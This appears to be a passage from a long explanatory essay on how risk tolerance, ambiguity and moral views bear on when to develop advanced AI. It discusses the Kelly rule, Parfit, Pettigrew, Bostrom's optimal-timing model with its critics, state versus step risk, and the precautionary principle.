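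### Ruin and the Kelly rule

Another argument against risking everything comes from repeated bets. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and a gambler can stake any share of their money on heads at even odds. Every dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so staking everything each time gives the highest expected wealth. After ten tosses, the average is 6.2 times the starting sum. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6 percent chance of ten heads in a row, which would multiply the money by 1,024, and in every other case the gambler ends up with nothing.

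John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule in 1956 for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For a bet at even odds, with probability p of winning, the best share to stake is

f = 2p − 1

The Kelly stake here is 20 percent of the gambler's money. In a typical run of six heads and four tails, the Kelly gambler finishes with 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ = 1.22 times the starting sum. Someone who stakes 40 percent each time finishes the same run with 0.98 times the starting sum, losing money even though every bet was favourable. As the tosses continue, the Kelly gambler becomes almost certain to be ahead of anyone who always stakes a different share.

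The blogger Scott Alexander applied the Kelly rule to AI in his 2023 essay *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He agreed that technology is on the whole a very good bet, and that people had done harm by being too cautious about nuclear power and new housing. Most technologies fail in limited ways, he argued, so society can absorb the losses and go on to the next. But developing a technology that could destroy the world risks everything on one bet, which the Kelly rule never permits.

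It is doubtful how far the Kelly rule applies to civilisation. The rule is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly gambler refuses any bet that could take everything, even if the chance of that is one in a billion. Applied literally to civilisation, the rule sets the highest acceptable risk of extinction at zero. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility uses the same curve for wealth but accepts a 36 percent risk of extinction in exchange for faster growth, because Jones gives death a utility of zero instead of minus infinity. Both results depend mostly on how bad extinction is assumed to be, which can't be determined from a rule for managing a gambler's money.

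The Kelly gambler also keeps money back because there will be another toss. If humanity faced only one gamble, there would be no long run in which a cautious strategy could do better, so the argument is more persuasive if AI is one gamble in a series. Suppose a civilisation takes fifty gambles like the one above, each with a 5 percent chance of destroying it and otherwise raising its value by a tenth. The expected value grows ninefold, but the chance of surviving all fifty is 8 percent. That is a good reason not to accept every gamble that looks favourable by itself. It is not an objection to expected utility itself, since someone maximising expected utility would also stop gambling if their returns diminished quickly enough. The loss of later opportunities also belongs in L, the loss from catastrophe, and can be counted there without the Kelly rule.

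Developers can also proceed in stages, building a somewhat more capable system and watching how it behaves before deciding whether to continue. The Kelly rule favours this kind of partial bet, so it supports slow, staged development at least as much as it supports abstaining. Staging works only if early failures are survivable and reveal what later systems would do. If a system can pass every test and then cause an irrecoverable catastrophe, developing in small steps does not limit the potential loss.

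Forgoing advanced AI can also risk ruin. Suppose that without it there is a 10 percent chance this century of a war or pandemic that ends civilisation, and that AI would halve that danger while adding a 5 percent risk of its own. The chance of survival is 90 percent without AI and 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, with it. Even someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would then choose to develop AI. These figures are invented, and a slightly larger AI risk would reverse the result. People who argue from the risk of ruin therefore still have to estimate the dangers both with and without AI.

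### Everyone at once

Unlike gambles over money, the risk of extinction also raises the question of whether deaths are worse when they happen together. Suppose one policy will certainly kill 1 percent of humanity, about 80 million people chosen by lottery, and another carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Both policies have the same expected number of deaths and give each person the same chance of dying. Someone who thinks the second is worse is catastrophe-averse, meaning that for the same expected number of deaths, they prefer many smaller losses to a small chance of an enormous one. AI policy involves a similar choice, because delay may lead to many separate deaths, while moving fast may risk killing everyone at once.

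Someone who doesn't mind gambles can still have a reason for catastrophe aversion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might last many times longer than it has so far.

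To put Parfit's view in numbers, count each 1 percent of humanity killed as a loss of 1, and let F be the further loss if no future generations live. A 1 percent chance of extinction then has an expected loss of

0.01 × (100 + F) = 1 + F/100

The certain death of 1 percent has a loss of 1. If F is 900, the chance of extinction is ten times as bad, and Parfit's remarks suggest that F is far larger. On a person-affecting view, F is zero and the two policies are equally bad.

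A risk-averse person can be catastrophe-averse even if F is zero. With the squared function, a 1 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 1.99 percent of people, since 0.99² is 0.9801. At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, the figure is about 2.6 percent. Extra weight on the worst outcome therefore makes the extinction gamble two or three times as bad, while counting future generations could make it thousands of times as bad. If someone rates a small extinction risk as vastly worse than an equal number of expected deaths, an impersonal view is the more likely explanation.

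There is also a case for the extinction gamble, which leaves a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and exposes everyone equally to the danger. In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that the wish to spread risks equally conflicts with the wish to avoid catastrophes. If one of two people will certainly die and the other is safe, there is exactly one death. Giving each an independent 50 percent chance of dying would be fairer, with the same expected number of deaths, but there would be a 25 percent chance that both die.

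Keeney's proof assumes that individual risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend it to linked risks and show when greater equality and greater correlation make a situation more catastrophic. For example, if a fair lottery kills exactly one of two people, each has a 50 percent risk of death and there is no chance that both die. If the two can only live or die together and each still has a 50 percent risk, the chance that both die rises to 50 percent.

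If an AI might kill everyone, then everyone faces the same risk. For any given level of individual danger, this risk is also as catastrophic as possible, because all the deaths would happen in one event. A person who cares most about fairness has some reason to prefer it to a hazard that always falls on the same few people, such as miners, while a person who is averse to catastrophe has the opposite preference.

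### Futures worse than extinction

All these arguments treat extinction as the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew (2022) drops that assumption in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* Longtermists hold that securing a long and good future should be among humanity's main priorities. Pettigrew argues that if they are also averse to risk, they might have to prefer extinction, because a long future could be terrible.

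His model has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In the best future, 10 billion people live like that for a billion years. In the worst, 10 billion people suffer just as intensely for the same length of time. The last column of the table gives the weight each future receives when r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
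|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Under expected utility, the long happy future outweighs the long miserable one because it is a hundred times likelier. Preventing extinction makes both likelier in the same proportion, so it is well worth doing. After the risk adjustment, the miserable future has nearly five times the weight of the happy one. Preventing extinction would then do more harm than good, and a donor should support a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. The risk aversion behind this result is fairly mild, since the same risk function lowered the cutoff in the AI example only from 9.1 percent to 6.2 percent.

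Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction, but it is sensitive to other assumptions. If the donation also makes good futures likelier relative to bad ones, it soon becomes better to prevent extinction at the exponent 1.5, though not at higher ones. The result also depends on how unlikely a long happy future is. If its probability were 1 in 1,000, and the miserable future were still a hundred times less likely, the same function would favour preventing extinction, because raising probabilities to the power 1.5 reduces very small ones by a far larger factor than moderate ones. Pettigrew is undecided about what to conclude, but he expects many readers to reject the longtermists' values or their consequentialism.

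He also argues that even people who are not risk-averse should choose this way, because they are choosing for others who are. That raises the separate question of imposing risks on people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *longtermism risk and extinction*, accepts his conclusion for risk-averse donors but rejects extending it to everyone. It also connects the argument to AI strategy, since what developers should do depends on how likely human extinction and a long miserable future are, and on how bad one would be compared with the other.

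Suppose the 5 percent risk in the AI example consists of a 4 percent chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 1 percent chance of lasting misery, worth −10. With more than two outcomes, Buchak's formula starts with the value of the worst one and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. With the squared function, going ahead is worth −10 + 0.9801 × 10 + 0.9025 × 11 = 9.73, down from 9.93. Expected utility falls by half as much, from 10.45 to 10.35. A risk-averse person who fears that AI could bring about lasting misery therefore has a stronger reason to slow down, whatever they think of extinction.

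Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make two practical replies to Pettigrew. First, if the aim is to avoid a miserable future, it is better to work directly against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever their attitude to risk, everyone should prefer that a given cut in the probability of misery raise the probability of a decent future rather than that of extinction. Second, hastening extinction might make misery more likely. People will not all agree to stop having children, so the realistic ways to hasten extinction are violent or reckless, such as engineered weapons or a rush to advanced AI. An AI built in haste might leave humanity alive but powerless. These replies do not change Pettigrew's ranking of the four futures, but they remove most of its practical force and give a risk-averse person no reason to welcome a faster AI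 race.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a problem for people who use risk aversion to argue for waiting. In their example, there is a 70 percent chance that civilisations on two planets will both become utopias, worth 100 each. Otherwise both will become dystopias, worth −100 each. With the squared function, the gamble on a single planet is worth −2, so people on the first planet would rather end their own civilisation. They can do so now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting them prevent civilisation on the other planet too. They think the gamble on that planet is also not worth taking, so they should welcome the new option. Yet acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, because waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. The case is far-fetched, but a pause in AI development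 is also meant to give people abilities they lack today, and a risk-weighted calculation can count that against pausing.

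## The risks and deaths that come from waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some of those who die during a delay might have lived had it arrived sooner. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about how to weigh these deaths against a chance that everyone dies at once.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to weigh the risks and deaths that come from waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, judged mainly by how long and how good their own lives would be. He takes a person-affecting view and leaves future generations for later work.

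### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. Someone who declines to play roulette stays safe, but a patient who declines surgery runs a small risk of death every day, and the risk accumulates. The patient may still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, if one is likely to arrive in time.

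The comparison fits individuals better than it fits humanity. Without a medical breakthrough, everyone now alive will die, but humanity can continue through new generations. The strength of the comparison therefore depends on the person-affecting view.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

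(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any catastrophe probability p below 97.1 percent. In the terms of the go-ahead rule, the loss L is 40 years and the gain G is 1,360, so the cutoff is 1,360/1,400. The next table shows how it changes if AI lengthens life less or also makes it better.

| Life expectancy after AI | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
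| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97 percent figure is the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, but that doesn't mean anyone should accept a risk that high. Bostrom notes that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 97 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400-year lives for the rest. Few people would accept either, and Parfit's reasoning about the survivors of a nuclear war implies that the chance of killing everyone is much worse.

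### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Each year of waiting, some people die of ordinary causes, while safety research reduces the risk from AI. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks the catastrophe probability. Expected life-years are highest if the launch takes place when that probability has fallen to

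p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. Someone who puts today's risk at 50 percent should then wait 9.4 years for it to fall to p*. The wait is eight months for someone who puts it at 20 percent, and someone who puts it at 5 percent should not wait.

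Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if the risk shrinks by 1 percent a year, because waiting achieves too little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent, and one year at 99 percent, because nearly all the risk is gone by then. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For a 95 percent risk that shrinks by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31 years.

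He adds three more assumptions one at a time. The table below shows the best wait after each addition, assuming throughout that the risk shrinks by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after AI also twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
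| Life-years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the extra years lie far in the future, while a catastrophe would take away the next few decades. It also lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent when the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it.

The prospect of a better life after AI shortens the optimal wait before launch, but only up to a point. If that life is good enough, the chance of living to see it matters most, and a person can lose that chance by dying before the launch or because AI is launched too soon. Even if life after AI were infinitely good, someone who faced an initial risk of 50 percent should wait 3.6 years. A large improvement in quality of life also reverses the effect of discounting, since an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner.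 With life twice as good and an initial risk of 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

### The effect of risk aversion

The last row of the table adds what Bostrom describes as a form of risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining life or die at once, and one reason may be that they value the thousandth year of life less than the next one. Bostrom applies the same kind of formula to life-years that Jones applied to consumption, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Without discounting, someone with that γ would consider an even chance of 40 years or immediate death about as good as 16 certain years, compared with 20 for someone with no risk aversion.

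The third and fourth rows differ only in risk aversion. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the wait rises from 6.7 years to 8.4, and the risk at launch falls from 25 percent to 21. Published estimates of risk aversion range from 0.15 to 0.35, which gives waits of 7.7 to 9.0 years. Other inputs matter more. Without risk aversion, lowering the initial risk from 50 to 20 percent removes the wait, and raising safety progress from 10 to 50 percent a year halves it.

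Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the result. That is true for the estimates of risk aversion (γ) he uses, but they are low. If γ were 0.5, an even chance of 40 years would be worth 10 certain years, and the wait would be about 10 years. The formula stops working when γ is 1 or more, because it then treats immediate death as infinitely bad.

Like Jones's γ, this parameter concerns how good the outcomes are. To test risk tolerance itself, one can keep life-years equal in value and apply Buchak's squared function to the gamble of launching. The best wait then rises from 6.7 years to 12.1, and the risk at launch falls to 14 percent. Two people with the same beliefs and values could therefore choose launch dates about five years apart. Both would still launch at a risk that most campaigners for a pause would consider far too high.

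### Priority for the worst off

The best launch date differs from person to person. The young can wait longer than the old and the sick, who may die during a long delay. People whose present lives are poor or miserable lose less if the launch fails. Prioritarians, who give extra moral weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than the models imply, though Bostrom does not calculate how much earlier.

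Poor countries have younger populations, which might give their people more time to wait. Bostrom replies that people in rich countries still have more years left on average, because their longer life expectancy outweighs their greater age.

If living past 70 adds little to a life, the old have already had nearly all they could want, while the young stand to lose decades. Giving priority to the worst off would then favour the young and a much later launch. Bostrom rejects this view because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

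### Going fast first and slowly later

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks researchers will make the fastest progress on safety just after they have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself and use it in their research. He expects progress to slow after that, as they run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk shrinks at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause before launch is under four months if the initial risk is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

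The result changes if the planner can also speed up the first five years. At an initial risk of 20 percent, the planner should build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, for which he has no measurements, and on developers' willingness to stop once they have a powerful system. If they would not stop, speeding up would still bring the benefits of AI sooner, but it would lose years of safety work without the rapid gains the pause was meant to provide.

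He also considers safety tests that more dangerous systems fail more often. With such tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, which gives higher expected utility than any fixed launch date.

### How much safety a year of delay must buy

A simpler calculation shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose that successful AI would end most deaths, and let m be the share of people who die in a year without it. If developers launch now, a person alive today survives with probability 1 − p₀. If they wait a year, that person must survive both the year and the launch, which has probability (1 − m) × (1 − p₁). Waiting is better if

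p₀ − p₁ > m × (1 − p₁)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. A year's delay is therefore justified only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, or by less if the risk is high. A risk of 5 percent would have to fall to about 4.3 percent. A risk of 50 percent would have to fall to 49.6 percent, because the people who die during the delay would have had a 50 percent chance of dying in the launch anyway. If the risk is below 0.75 percent, no amount of safety work in that year could justify the wait.

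Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is more than three times the actual rate. It gives the right average number of remaining years, but most people alive today are fairly young, so it places too many deaths in the near future and makes short delays look too harmful. With today's death rate and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent risk should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less if the calculation includes the ageing of people alive today. This correction matters more than his adjustment for risk aversion.

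The break-even figure also depends on what a person counts as a loss.

| What counts | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Lives of existing people, if AI ends most deaths | 0.75 percentage points |
| Life-years of existing people, if AI adds 20 years to each life | 0.25 |
| Life-years of everyone who could live in the next million years | 0.001 |

In the second row, each person who dies during the delay loses the 20 years that AI would have added, while the average person would lose 60 years in a catastrophe. In the third row, each person who dies during the delay loses 1,400 years, for a total of about 87 billion life-years. Extinction would eliminate about 8,000 trillion life-years, if 8 billion people could otherwise be alive at any given time for the next million years. These figures ignore the small effect of the remaining risk.

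The third row takes an impersonal view. Bostrom showed in 2003 that this view can justify very long delays if they make extinction less likely. Many of its supporters find it very hard to believe that only existing people matter. If everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, no existing person's life would have to be shorter, yet most people would consider it a disaster.

Person-affecting views also have serious defenders. One participant in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that people who devote their lives to helping others sincerely hold such views, and argued that creating new happy people is not obviously altruistic while others are suffering. The impersonal view also has a hard consequence, since on the figures above it would justify letting 62 million people die to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in 100,000.

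### State risk and step risk

Delay can also endanger humanity as a whole. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from step risk, which comes with a particular advance. Nuclear war is a state risk because every year with large arsenals adds to the chance of war. The danger that the first superintelligence escapes control is mainly a step risk, so waiting does not increase it and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

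Suppose that wars and engineered diseases carry a state risk of extinction of 0.2 percent a year until AI provides good defences, and that AI itself carries a step risk of 5 percent. If AI takes 50 years to arrive, the total risk is 14.0 percent. If it takes 25 years, the state risk has half as long to build up, and the total is 9.6 percent. Faster progress is therefore safer unless hurrying raises the step risk from 5 percent to more than 9.6 percent.

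In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster technological progress can lower the total chance of an existential catastrophe even if it raises the risk in the near term. On their account, faster progress means the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people give up more consumption for safety because consumption has diminishing returns. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. According to Bostrom's summary of an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is now in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

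Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that the argument can fail if governments respond badly enough or if speed itself adds enough danger. Both could happen with AI. Safety research takes time as well as money, so reaching superintelligence sooner may well be more dangerous. Their model is better evidence against slowing technology in general than against slowing AI, the technology whose risk depends most on preparation.

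State risk nevertheless gives people who count future generations a reason to limit delay. If AI would remove a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 percent, a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, far more than the 0.001 in the table. In a 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom also summarises, the best launch date similarly comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

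A pause can also raise the state risk if it comes at the wrong time. If AI systems already help people make biological weapons, pausing at that point leaves the world exposed to such weapons without the defences that better systems might provide. Bostrom finds that if the death rate doubled once such systems existed, the best pauses would be somewhat shorter.

### Objections to Bostrom's timing argument

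The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed that Bostrom, a leading writer on existential risk, had published a case for speed. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. He calls the passage that says so "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom tell alarmed readers that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish that analysis first and putting off the impersonal one, which might come too late.

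In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it helps to study the parts separately, which is a reasonable approach. He had written several earlier papers from the impersonal view. One critic complained that the paper nevertheless states some claims as if they held on any moral view, including the claim that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. The paper's conclusion does name the person-affecting perspective two sentences before the analogy, but readers will miss that condition if they see the analogy quoted alone.

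Häggström also objects that Bostrom considers people's well-being but ignores most of what they want. He expects that few ordinary people, if asked, would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Jan Kulveit argues similarly, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answers that concern for parents and grandparents, which favours speed, roughly balances concern for children and grandchildren, which favours waiting.

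That answer works for living relatives, but nothing similar offsets a wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish would need a separate analysis. How strong the wish is remains uncertain. One participant argued that falling birth rates and short-sighted politics show that most people care little about the distant future. He or she also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and much longer for nuclear waste. Both could be right, since people may care about the future but care more about their own health.

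Another objection in the same discussion is that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. In the simplest model, people with 40 years left should accept any gamble with more than a 2.9 percent chance of 1,400-year lives, even if failure kills everyone. If any past generation had taken such a gamble, humanity would probably have ended. A defender can reply that the generation would have been right to take it for its own sake, but anyone glad to have been born will find that hard to accept.

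Other critics say superintelligence is not the only route to a longer life, because medicine might slow ageing or cryonics might preserve people until doctors could revive them. Bostrom's main tables leave out these possibilities. If people had a 20 percent chance of reaching 1,400-year lives by other means, the cutoff for acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 percent to 78 percent. With a 50 percent chance, it would fall to 49 percent.

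Bostrom separately considers a breakthrough against aging. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Fewer people would die during that wait than in ten years at current rates. But when he assumes that, as soon as a launch becomes possible, death rates fall to the level AI would achieve, the best pauses lengthen only modestly at a 3 percent discount rate, because researchers make most of their safety gains early and discounting still makes people impatient. At 1.5 percent the pauses are longer. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although his conclusions depend on it.

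Bostrom also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody can choose the launch date. A pause might come too early, drive the work to less careful developers, or become permanent. Computing hardware might also improve during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. People who share his values and risk tolerance may still disagree with these predictions about how pauses would work.

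### Values or risk tolerance?

Most of the objections concern values, such as whether to count future people, whether to give priority to the old, and whether to respect wishes that go beyond a person's own well-being. If state risk is ignored, counting future people lowers the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay from 0.75 percentage points to 0.001. The objections about other anti-ageing treatments and the rate of safety progress concern facts. Häggström's demand that most of humanity give informed consent raises a separate moral question about who may impose a risk.

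Risk aversion can explain little of why some people would refuse even a 1 percent risk in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. In the simplest model, where every year of life has equal value, the squared risk function lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97 percent to 83 percent. At Buchak's limit of reasonable caution, it is still 75 percent. Risk aversion alone would lower it to 1 percent only if the exponent were about 350, and someone with that attitude would turn down almost any gamble in ordinary life. People who refuse a 1 percent risk probably care about more than their own survival, do not believe AI would deliver the extra centuries, or value those centuries differently from the way Bostrom's model assumes.

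## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown

People who refuse a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe may also doubt that anyone can know the risk is 1 percent. The calculations so far have assumed that each person has a single estimate of the danger, but credible people offer very different estimates and nobody can show which is right. Decision theorists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves "ambiguity." Two people who would accept the same gambles at known odds may make different choices when the odds are ambiguous.

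### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a choice between two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also holds 100 balls, but nobody knows how many are red and how many are black. A player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn and wins $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn.

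People who prefer the first urn whichever color they bet on dislike not knowing the odds, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. No estimate of the odds can explain their preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red should think the second holds fewer than 50 red balls. If they also prefer it when betting on black, they should think the second holds fewer than 50 black balls, and both can't be true. Diminishing returns can't explain the preference either, because the prize is the same. Extra weight on the worst outcome can't explain it, because someone who puts the chance of winning at 50 percent for both urns would weight both bets the same way.

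In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that fits such choices. A person considers every credible set of probabilities, judges each option by its expected utility under the set least favourable to it, and picks the option that does best. If the second urn might hold anything from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth $30 to someone who values every dollar equally, while a bet on the first urn is worth $50. The rule is less extreme than maximin, which ignores probabilities even when people know them. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance, where a person gives more weight to bad outcomes whether or not the odds are known.

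The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected that a player can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to name. The chance of winning is then 50 percent whatever the second urn holds. But this works only because the player can bet on either colour. People deciding about AI have no opposite bet that they could win if AI killed everyone, so Raiffa's objection is a weaker argument against caution about AI than against preferring the first urn.

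### The same evidence and different decisions

Suppose credible estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe if developers go ahead run from 0.1 to 8 percent. Dan and Ella both accept this range, and both have a risk cutoff of 5 percent. Dan uses the midpoint of the range, while Ella plans for the highest estimate.

If the gain from success is 1, a 5 percent cutoff implies that the loss from catastrophe is 19. Going ahead is worth 1 − 20p, where p is the probability of catastrophe, and stopping is worth 0.

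| Estimate used | Catastrophe probability | Value of going ahead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.1% | 0.98 | Go ahead |
| Midpoint (Dan) | 4.05% | 0.19 | Go ahead |
| Highest (Ella) | 8% | −0.60 | Stop |

If Dan and Ella knew that the risk was exactly 4 percent, they would both go ahead. They have the same risk tolerance and differ only in how they deal with ambiguity. So someone with a p(doom) of 4 percent and a cutoff of 5 percent can want to stop without being inconsistent, because their 4 percent may be a best guess in which they have little confidence.

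People can also take a position between Dan's and Ella's by giving some weight to the highest estimate and the rest to the lowest. With this range and cutoff, anyone who gives the highest estimate more than 62 percent of the weight will stop.

Dan and Ella also respond to different evidence. If new research narrowed the range to between 3.2 and 4.9 percent, the midpoint would stay at 4.05 percent and Dan would still go ahead, but Ella would switch from stopping to going ahead. If the research instead ruled out every estimate below 3 percent, the midpoint would rise to 5.5 percent and Dan would stop, while Ella's decision to stop would not change. An ambiguity-averse person can therefore have a reason to pause for research that is unlikely to change anyone's best guess.

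Both rules have weaknesses. Dan's midpoint depends on which average he uses. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for estimates that differ by large factors, would give 0.9 percent. Ella's decision depends on whom she considers credible. If she included Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent, she would stop even if her cutoff were 90 percent, no matter how many experts agreed with him. A person can instead weight each forecaster by their record and arguments to get a single probability. Ella can reply that nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction, so the weights would be guesses too.

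### Who has to prove what

A society may never have to settle on one probability if it decides who has the burden of proof. It can presume that AI development is safe until someone shows otherwise, or it can presume danger and require developers to show that their work is safe.

Suppose again that the cutoff is 5 percent. If critics have the burden of proof, they must show that the risk is above 5 percent, so even the lowest credible estimate must exceed it. If developers have the burden, even the highest credible estimate must fall below 5 percent.

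| Credible estimates | Presumed safe | Midpoint | Presumed dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 4% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.1% to 8% | Go ahead | Go ahead | Stop |
| 3% to 8% | Go ahead | Stop | Stop |
| 6% to 8% | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In the two middle rows, the evidence proves neither side's case, so the outcome depends on the presumption. This is likely to happen with catastrophic risks. To show directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a risk is below 5 percent, a tester needs 59 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run such trials for human extinction, so each side has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of weaker systems and arguments about how stronger ones would behave.

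Unlike ambiguity aversion, the burden of proof also affects who gathers the evidence. If developers can't proceed until they demonstrate safety, they have a reason to pay for safety research. If critics must demonstrate danger, developers gain little from looking for danger, although they have the best access to their own systems.

People on both sides can think of their presumption as the cautious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, illustrated this in 2001 with a toll bridge. A conservative forecaster of its revenue assumes half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative engineer designs the bridge for ten times as many. A researcher who declines to predict anything dramatic about AI is being conservative as a forecaster, but that doesn't make it conservative to build AI as if nothing dramatic could happen.

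### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn caution under uncertainty into a rule. A weak version, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. This version permits but doesn't require a government to slow AI when estimates of the risk range from 0.1 to 8 percent. A strong version holds that people must take precautions whenever they can't rule out serious harm.

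Some versions of the principle also assign the burden of proof. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, applies such a version to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It argues that the principle requires proponents of AGI to show that the risks are manageable, but does not ban the technology.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several motives for supporting a precautionary principle. Some supporters think experience shows that regulators wait too long for certainty. Others want to protect health, the environment or future generations. Philosophers also study the principle as a rule of rational choice for when people can't assign probabilities, and this motive is closest to Ella's.

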